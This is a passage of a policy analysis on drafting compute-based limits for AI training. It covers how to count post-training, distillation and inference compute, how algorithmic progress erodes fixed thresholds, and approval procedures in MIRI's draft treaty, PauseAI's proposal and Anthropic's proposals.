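That generosity makes the one-third rule a poor fit for a pause. DeepSeek-R1's post-training produced a reasoning model with about a quarter as much compute as the rest of its training, so another company could have done the same work and stayed below the one-third limit. MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. It bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train an existing model, a tenth of what the EU's rule allows for Kimi K2. The Commission wants to know which company should do the paperwork for a modified model, while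 MIRI wants to prevent large modifications altogether.

### Numerical precision

A chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, a ratio MIRI also uses in its calculation. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

An early proposal for limiting large training runs would have weighted them, converting every run into "standard FLOP":

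| Number format | Standard FLOP per multiplication |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.7 |
| 8-bit | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 |
| 64-bit | 1.33 |

The proposal offered the weights only as a first suggestion. It recommended setting them by training otherwise identical models in different formats and comparing how well they predict text.

Weighting makes little difference. Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers raises the count by 20%, which is less than the 30% error the Commission allows in developers' estimates. Erben and colleagues also report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The simpler rule seems good enough if it counts operations rather than chip-hours, because a chip performs more operations per hour at lower precision.

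Computation is harder to count for some experimental models, which store each parameter in a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such a model, based on the energy each operation uses. A rule that counted every addition as one operation would give a much higher total. The drafter needs to state whether the limit counts every operation equally or weights operations by energy.

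### Counting a model's whole history

The proposal for standard FLOP would count all computation in a model's history since September 2021. This includes the training of any older model it builds on, the training of any model that wrote part of its data, and the histories of those models in turn. Runs above one threshold would need inspectors, and runs above a higher one would be forbidden by default. The only exception was that no earlier computation would count for models that start from random numbers and learn from text that provably existed before September 2021.

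This definition covers distillation, merging and modification without a separate rule for each. But the web now contains a lot of text written by AI models. If a dataset includes one page by a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, all of that compute counts towards the new model's total, because the proposal doesn't scale it by the model's share of the data. The student's billion-parameter model described earlier took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. If its training data included recent web text, its official total could be more than 100,000 times as high. The student couldn't calculate this total, because many of the companies involved keep their models' training compute secret.

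A workable version would count only the models that a developer deliberately used, either by starting from their parameters or by training on text generated with them. Even then, a large model would add its full compute to the total of every small model distilled from it. Most of those small models would be weaker than the large one, so it would make little sense to allow the large model and ban the small ones.

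### One model, three totals

Suppose a company has a dense model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and wants a cheaper one with 30 billion. It uses the large model to generate 20 trillion tokens of private text, keeps the better half of that text, and trains the small model on it from scratch.

The company then applies reinforcement learning. The small model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts at problems, and the company uses 2 trillion of those tokens to update the model's parameters. The example leaves out the computation needed to grade the attempts.

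Training a model takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while generating text takes only 2 because the model only runs forward. The first, narrow definition counts only the operations that adjust the small model. The second follows the European Commission's rules for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the third also counts the training of the large model.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Narrow | Commission | With large model's training |
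|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the large model | 6 × 300 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Write the text | 2 × 300 billion × 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train the small model | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the attempts | 2 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Update on the attempts | 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
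| **Total** | | | **2.2 × 10^24** | **1.5 × 10^25** | **4.2 × 10^25** |

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the company may train the small model under the narrow definition but not under the other two. The test Erben and colleagues proposed would include the attempts but not the text, for a total of about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Commission and its own advisers would disagree about whether this model exceeds the limit.

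The definition matters less if the limit is far from these totals. All three are above MIRI's limit of 10^24 and below the 10^26 limit in California's and New York's laws. A drafter can test a definition by applying it to models near the intended limit and checking whether it changes which ones exceed that limit.

Nearly all of the gap between the first two totals comes from the computation used to generate text with the large model. The company can calculate this because it owns the model. A developer that bought the text from another company might not know how many parameters the model had, so the rule would need a default figure, like the one the Commission sets for modifications.

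### Inference compute

None of these totals includes the computation used to run the finished model, known as inference. No existing regime attaches duties to that computation, according to *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study of how governments could regulate inference.

Yet inference compute also affects what a model can do. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the small model in the example uses 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it makes 100 separate attempts, reasoning for 50,000 tokens in each, and submits the best, it uses 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 5,000 times as much, with no change in its training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a common pattern in which each tenfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy by a similar number of points.

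*Beyond Training* uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to show how large the effect could be. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly.

Adding up all the computation that users ever use on a model would be the simplest way to count inference, but it would mostly measure popularity. Generating a trillion tokens a day with the small model would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP daily and pass the Commission's total for its training in about eight months. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that inference often takes substantially more compute than training for frontier models. A threshold based on lifetime compute would therefore cover a popular but harmless chatbot while missing a dangerous model with few users.

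Compute per task would be a better guide to ability, but the law would have to define a task. This is difficult when an AI agent works for days, calls on other models and divides the work among copies of itself. Someone would also have to record the compute used for each task. A cloud company can identify the few customers who rent enough chips for a large training run, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. As *Beyond Training* points out, monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has records to inspect.

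*Beyond Training* rates twenty methods of monitoring inference, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it, and finds that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. But this assumes that the company running the model cooperates. It rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state with strong technical resources.

Even with good records, a drafter could not simply count inference toward the compute limit in a training ban. The developer has to know before training whether the run is legal, but users decide how much inference compute to spend after the model has been trained, and the developer may not be the company running it. A limit on inference would have to be a separate rule about use, with duties for the companies that run models and perhaps for their customers. Erben and colleagues likewise leave inference out of thresholds for developers, except where it is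 part of training, as when a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning.

A training ban can account for inference only indirectly, by setting a lower limit on training computation. If the illustration in *Beyond Training* were accurate, the ban would have to cover all training above 10^24 FLOP to prevent the abilities that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has when it answers directly.

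## Updating the limit as smaller and cheaper models improve

Better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. If a compute limit stays at the same number of FLOP, it may stop a dangerous model in the year the limit becomes law but allow an equally dangerous one a few years later.

Kimi K2, released a year after Llama 3.1 405B, outscored it with a twelfth of the compute. Llama was not especially efficient for its time, so the comparison exaggerates how fast efficiency typically improves, but anyone drafting a limit has to plan for the efficient developers.

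### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose an ability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ r^t

and it falls to a limit L after

t = ln(C₀ ÷ L) ÷ ln(r) years

If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP now and the limit is 10^24, the ratio is 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6. The result then depends on r, for which Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60.

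| Yearly factor (r) | FLOP needed after one year | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would become legal to train in one to four years, and could be trained without monitoring in two to eight years.

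The delay gained by lowering the limit grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. If the compute needed for an ability falls sixfold each year (r = 6), a limit ten times lower keeps that ability above the limit for only 1.3 more years.

### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

Nobody can measure r directly, because each year's best models differ from the previous year's in both compute and methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and the improvement in methods at two- to sixfold a year. Researchers need a statistical model to separate the two effects.

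Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the ability scores that they had calculated by combining many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability A depends on its training compute F in this way:

A = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much ability rises when compute grows and methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models that one developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every frontier model and see how fast it rose, which was 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

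r = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

On the same scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year overall. Better methods alone therefore accounted for a little over half of the progress, and those gains could continue under a rule that froze training compute. Two years of gains from better methods would roughly equal the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The estimate of six is very sensitive to k because k appears in an exponent. The table shows the result from each of Meta's model families alone.

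| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly factor (r) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7–50 |

A low k means that extra compute helps little, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues do not know why the LLaMA 3.1 models give such a low k. They are suspicious of the figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

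The estimates also differ in what they measure. The figure of six is based on the most capable models at each date. Using the models with the best methods instead, whatever their size, raises the central estimate to nine, with a range of 3 to 40. The estimate of 60, from Aaron Scher of MIRI, is for catching up, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an ability that some model already has.

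How fast developers catch up with existing models is closer to what a drafter needs to know than how fast the frontier advances. Catching up is also easier, partly because developers can train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded such distilled models from their data because some of their ability comes from the compute used to train the stronger model, which isn't in their own totals. The EU's counting rules also leave out that compute, so a limit that uses them will probably erode faster than sixfold a year.

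### Whether progress would continue at the same rate under a limit

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the measured progress may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in large runs than in small ones. As compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, developers got more out of methods they already had, and researchers recorded this as progress in methods.

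Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts designs might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 75% in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer limited to small runs would benefit little from such a method.

Small-scale experiments fit this account. Patel and Han measured gains from better data and better model designs that multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. However, they used only public methods and data, and the companies' private ones may have improved faster.

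There is some reason to expect a low limit to erode more slowly than the trend at the frontier suggests, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because researchers working under a limit would look for methods that help small runs. They have had little reason to do so while they could train larger models. A drafter could reasonably plan for a factor of six, but should also check what happens to the rule at a factor of 20 or more.

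### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took "considerably less". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to a model's abilities.

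These figures include post-training, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified afterwards, and so does the count in California's SB 53.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because a single model above 10^26 operations is enough to bring a developer under the law. But according to the National Law Review, developers must publish a report on a new model only if it is above the threshold. Anthropic could release a state-of-the-art model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train without having to publish a report on it. The law would not apply at all to a company that never exceeded 10^26, however capable its models were.

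Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who told backslashN that the strongest models may be exceptions, was referring to Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov supposes that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then need a third as much compute. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching a later version would take more. Even by these figures, which are an outsider's guesses, one year of new methods cut the compute needed to match one of the best models of 2026 to the limit in California's law.

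The disclosure also matters for plans that allow research to continue and depend on monitoring large clusters. One of these, Plan A, would make all advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough for their dangerous use. That assumption fails if small, unmonitored clusters soon become sufficient, as backslashN fears. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

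The detection figures in *How to Catch a GPU* show how this could happen. A run of 10^26 FLOP now needs 10,000 H100s for 117 days, and satellites can usually find a cluster of that size. At r = 6, training a model with the same ability would take 1,000 chips after 1.3 years and 100 chips after 2.6 years, too few for satellites to detect.

Nesov replies to backslashN that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If they first appear well above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have more time. The disclosure is evidence about today's Claude models, which people are using without a catastrophe. It does not show how much compute a dangerous model would need, but it does shorten the time between the first dangerous model and when inspectors can no longer find the people copying it.

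### What runs on one graphics card

Reports about capable small models often confuse the memory needed to run a model with the compute needed to train it. To run a model, a computer must hold its parameters in memory. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but they can round it to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

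Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has a version of exactly that size. On Epoch AI's index it is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the strongest models when Anthropic released it in June 2024. By this measure, a model that could run on a single consumer card was about nine months behind the frontier. The true lag may have been longer, because the index's error ranges are several points wide and rounding to 4 bits weakens the model a little. If the lag has stayed the same, a consumer card could now run a model about as good as the frontier models of March 2026.

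Phones have less memory and run weaker models. The small language model in the European Commission's worked example has 3.8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes about 1.9 gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold.

A dense model of 27 billion parameters runs on a home computer, but training it still requires a data centre. With 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, training takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 at the speed MIRI assumes would need about 78 years, and a gaming card would need longer. MIRI's ban would cover this training run.

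Kimi K2 took only slightly more compute to train, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At 4 bits its trillion parameters occupy 520 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven H100s to hold them. A compute limit treats the two models almost identically, although Kimi K2 needs a server and the other model runs on a home computer.

A parameter limit would restrict the large model, which mostly runs in data centres where inspectors could monitor its use, and allow the small one, whose use nobody can monitor. Training on more tokens also improves small models without adding parameters, so regulators would have only test scores on which to base updates to the limit.

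Small models have improved partly by learning from large ones. A ban on training larger models would eventually cut off this source of progress, though the outputs of existing large models would remain available. Models that run on a graphics card would then catch up with the most capable models, which would have stopped improving.

Barnett instead thinks limits on compute would break down when one consumer card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100 delivers about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP today, one H100 could train it in a year after 7.3 years of progress at r = 3, 4.5 years at r = 6, or 2 years at r = 60. Consumer cards would reach that point somewhat later.

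### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. Current laws allow the limit to be revised, but their drafters mostly had increases in mind. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes the state's yearly review to concern that growing compute budgets would bring more developers under SB 53. In Europe, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising the limit suits a rule aimed at the leading developers, but not one based on how dangerous a model is.

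California's procedure is also slow. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The legislature then has to act on the recommendation. At r = 6, a limit becomes six times weaker in the year between reports, before any legislative delay.

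The review criteria are more useful to a drafter than the timetable. Those listed in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include that developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to verify the result. A scheduled reduction does well on all three because the law states the next year's limit in advance.

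Suppose a law sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP and divides it by six each year. The limit falls to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, 2.8 × 10^23 after two and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. Two problems appear within those three years.

Enforcement is one constraint on how far the limit can be lowered. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, can complete 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP in about 34 days. Scheduled reductions can keep the legal limit in step with the danger only while inspectors can detect training runs that exceed it. Below that point, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises them to expand the monitored stock of chips over time or to make it large from the start.

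Lowering the limit also increases the number of people it affects, especially as the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If the limit were cut sixfold each year for three years, the cost of a training run at the limit would fall from Heim and Koessler's $7 million to about $15,000, which a university course or a hobbyist with savings could afford.

Even a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOPs attracts this objection. In October 2026 David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked a draft federal safety bill that used this threshold and that he attributed to Anthropic. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the threshold at about a hundredth of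 the compute behind leading models.

Kaplan's disclosure that frontier Claude models used at most ten times the proposed threshold weakens the second point. The first point still holds, and it applies more strongly to a falling limit. Small training runs can be dangerous only if better methods have made them so, but those methods reduce the compute that harmless runs need at the same rate, so a falling limit stops both.

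A schedule can also lower the limit at the wrong rate. If the law cuts the limit threefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold, the limit will be eight times too high after three years, and if the rates are reversed, it will be eight times too low. An agency could try to adjust the schedule to measured progress, but the measurements are noisy. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two or three months, but the same method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the speed had not changed.

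An agency with its own computers could track progress better by repeating Patel and Han's experiment every year, training small models with the newest methods and data and comparing them with last year's. It would need access to the companies' private methods, or it would measure only what they had chosen to publish. It would also have to run some larger tests, because some improvements appear only at scale.

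Legislatures act slowly, so a law that requires a new vote for each reduction will be out of date most of the time. The limit should probably fall by default, with the agency able to suspend the cut for a year if it can show that methods have stopped improving.

### Whether a compute limit also slows research

If researchers need large amounts of compute to discover better methods, a compute limit might slow the progress that makes it less effective. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 past innovations in pretraining that were used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

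Many of the experiments used very little compute by today's standards. The transformer, on which nearly all current language models depend, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. At MIRI's assumed speed, a single H100 could repeat that work in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, was tested on a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

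Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have made under a cap. If nobody could have used more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or more hardware than eight H100s, about half would still have been possible. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Those caps are far stricter than any pause proposal. They would limit the total compute a research group uses over a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. Pause proposals usually limit each training run, so a company under a limit of 10^24 FLOP could still do a thousand experiments of 10^23. It could also use the chips freed from large runs for these experiments. A limit on runs might therefore speed up research into efficient methods, at least at first.

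Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If a few discoveries account for most of the gains, the effect of a cap depends on whether researchers could have made those few under it, as they could have with the transformer. Barnett also counted only the experiments in the original papers, although researchers had often run failed ones beforehand or needed larger tests afterwards to confirm that a method worked at scale. On the other hand, people with less compute would have planned their experiments more carefully. The study leaves out post-training and the companies' unpublished methods.

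Caps may become more effective as research uses more compute. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of training, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP in total and about 1,000 H100s. A hardware cap well below that level would then hinder researchers, but only if they need that much compute and have not been using it just because they had it.

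### Restricting research

If researchers can still find better methods under compute limits, a long pause has to restrict the research itself. Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. MIRI's draft treaty includes them for the same reason.

PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of methods that let existing models run better. It cites the transformer as a single publication that had enormous effects, and compares enforcement to government bans on illegal pornography.

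A publication ban would slow people who depend on published work, including anyone running a secret project with a few hundred chips. It would slow frontier companies much less, because they already keep their best methods secret and would go on using them internally. It would also leave regulators knowing less about how quickly their limit was becoming less effective. Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes companies share their advances, so that none gains a lead by researching in secret. Sharing looked safer when a frontier model seemed to require a cluster too large to hide.

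PauseAI's wording also covers algorithms but not data. In Patel and Han's experiment, about two-thirds of the efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from better data. A better method of filtering web text, for example, would fall outside the wording because it is not a training algorithm. To stop this source of progress, governments would have to restrict the publication of datasets and the software for cleaning them, which scientists in many other fields also use.

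A ban on doing the research goes further than a ban on publishing it, and would be harder to enforce than a limit on training. Inspectors can count chips, but an idea for a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of the researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited the best of them into a secret programme might have trouble hiding their absence.

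This would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or governments would not open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. A country could find it as hard to prove that it has no secret programme as to hide one.

The greater difficulty in restricting research may be AI that can do the research itself. Interviews only help monitor human researchers, and Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads a growing share of the company's AI research. If a model that anyone can run can find better training methods, governments would have to monitor how people use such models, and the small number of human experts would no longer make enforcement easier. Restrictions on research are therefore most useful if they begin before AI can do the restricted work, which is also when governments have the least evidence that they are necessary.

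### Limits on hardware

PauseAI also proposes limiting advances in chips, for instance through controls on chip design and on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. This would help less than the research restrictions, because chips improve about 1.3-fold a year in computation per dollar, while methods improve at least threefold.

PauseAI warns of a time when someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. Suppose such a model would cost $70 million today, Heim and Koessler's figure for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If methods improved sixfold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the cost would fall to $7,000 in about 4.5 years. Freezing hardware prices would extend this to 5.1 years.

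Controls on who may own chips and what the chips can do are more promising than controls on chip performance. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations and stop when they reach a licensed amount. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can interfere with them through the chip's control software.

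*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such metering and another 4 years to get it into enough of the world's chips, or at least five and a half years in total. At r = 6, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period would take about 5 × 10^21 at the end, or about two months on a single H100. Even at r = 3, it would take about 2.4 × 10^23, which 16 H100s could complete in under six months. Chips already sold without meters would also remain in use until governments collected them or they wore out.

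## Approving or refusing a training run

A ban involves no applications, but an approval requirement needs an agency to receive them, decide on them before training starts, and then check that developers do what they declared. MIRI's draft treaty sets out this procedure step by step, while PauseAI's proposal names the agency but leaves most of the procedure unspecified.

### Who must apply, and when

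MIRI's draft requires approval for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer's government reports the run to the treaty's technical body before training begins. That body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and may let them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

The agency PauseAI proposes would decide whether to approve a model before training and again before deployment. For the second decision, independent testers would check the finished model for dangerous capabilities, and the agency would allow its use only if they found none.

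Anthropic's first proposal of 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June), applies only to release. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would review the developer's own tests, and the government could then block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research. A later draft bill, which Politico obtained, set narrow grounds for blocking a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

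Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in November that went further. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, explains that the plan would also let the government block a training run inside a company and would require developers to assess a model's risks when training starts. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". Amodei does not present the plan as a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

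| Proposal | Before training | During training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Approval from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Monitoring and power to pause the run | Officials may test the model, mainly to revise the limits |
| PauseAI | Approval at the lower level, ban at the upper level unless safety is guaranteed | Oversight | Approval after independent tests |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No approval | No approval | Independent evaluation, and government may block |
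| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessment, and government may block | Outside evaluators inside the company | Testing, and government may block |

A power to block is weaker than an approval requirement. If the agency has too few staff to review a planned run, the developer can start anyway unless it needs approval. Congress has so far shown more interest in a power to block. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power of this kind.

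### What the applicant declares

MIRI's draft requires the application to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the data centre, must approve the run in writing. Inspectors from either country can refuse the run or demand changes. Engineers often have to adjust a large run while it is under way, so the technical body also agrees in advance to a set of small changes that the engineers may make and report.

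A drafter should add the model's purpose and the developer's plan for protecting it from theft to MIRI's minimum list. The authority needs to know the purpose if it is to grant exceptions for medicine or driving, and it needs to know the plan because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

| Item | What the authority can establish before training |
|---|---|
| Compute | A good estimate, from parameters and tokens or from chips and hours |
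| Data | Sources and general content, by sampling and searching |
| Methods | Whether the code uses only permitted techniques |
| Purpose | What the applicant says it is |
| Security | Whether the building, computers and staff controls meet a standard |
| The model's abilities | A forecast with a wide margin of error |
| How the model will behave | Very little |

Even with access to all the training data, inspectors could not read it all. By the usual rule of thumb, a run at MIRI's upper limit would use about 1.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 10,000 years to finish. Inspectors would have to use software to search for specific material, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, and could miss anything they had not thought to search for.

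### The list of permitted methods

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors check that a planned run stays below the compute limit and that its code uses only techniques on a whitelist. They can check both from the application, and they do not have to judge whether the model will be safe. MIRI expects the whitelist to permit algorithms that existed before the treaty, so a newer one in the code would be evidence of illegal research. The main protection against a dangerous model is the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the whitelist keeps new methods from making that ban ineffective.

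The draft defines methods broadly, to include model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data. One drawback is that developers could not use a new safety technique in a monitored run until the technical body had added it, because it would also count as a new training method. Engineers can also combine old techniques in new ways, so inspectors would need a rule for when a combination counts as a new method. The draft leaves that rule to the technical body.

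### What it would take to guarantee safety

PauseAI's agency would have the much harder task of deciding whether the safety of a model above the upper level "can be guaranteed". No accepted test for this exists, and MIRI concedes in the commentary on its draft that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

Nor can experience with earlier models provide a guarantee, as a standard calculation shows. If each model has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that n models cause none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a reasonable upper bound on the risk after n harmless models:

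p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If none of them causes a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is about 4% per model. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, a ban is still worthwhile at 0.1%, and lowering the bound to that level would take about 3,000 harmless models. The calculation also assumes that the next model is like the earlier ones, but a developer usually wants to train it because it will be more capable.

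An agency that took "guaranteed" literally would therefore refuse every application. If it accepted weaker evidence, such as good test results from a smaller model and a plan for monitoring the larger one, developers would soon learn which documents were enough, and approval would become a formality. The word "guaranteed" doesn't determine which of these would happen, so the outcome would depend on who ran the agency and how much political pressure they faced.

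### Who should bear the burden of proof

Defenders of strict licensing reply that the developer should have to show that a model is safe, rather than the regulator having to prove it dangerous, because the developer creates the risk and profits from the model. Putting the burden on the developer also gives the party with the most information a reason to disclose it, which helps answer the old objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Amodei acknowledges that objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework.

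The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends this for a centralised project to build AI as capable as people. The project would need a new safety case before each stage of development, and a board of technical experts would have the legal power to stop it from training a new model.

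The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence for frontier models is always inconclusive at present, so a rule that puts the burden on the developer and requires a guarantee amounts to a ban. PauseAI accepts that such a ban could be permanent. This is a good argument for a ban, but it does not make the approval procedure more useful.

A drafter who wants this result should write a ban and separately state the conditions for ending it. MIRI's draft does roughly this. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field that has solved alignment problems for years, and agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence. A single applicant could not meet either condition by improving its application, because both depend on the state of scientific knowledge as a whole.

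A drafter who wants some applications to succeed has to replace "guaranteed" with a standard that evidence can meet. For example, the law might require the developer to show that the model could not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and it might specify which kinds of test count as evidence. Such a standard would not cover dangers that nobody has thought of, which pause advocates fear most.

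### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Governments already put the burden of proof on the makers of other dangerous products. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. It can do this because it is allowed to make the drug first and test it on animals, then on gradually larger groups of people. It does not need a regulator's permission to synthesise a molecule in a laboratory. Medicine licensing is therefore a model for approving the release of an AI system, but offers little guidance on whether to allow its training.

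Amodei prefers to compare AI regulation to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He wants technical tests and audits, after which the government could block or reverse a model's release. Aviation regulators also rely on prototypes, test flights, and standards based on a century of accidents. If a prototype crashes, the damage is local and the manufacturer can ground the other aircraft, but a developer cannot withdraw a stolen model from use.

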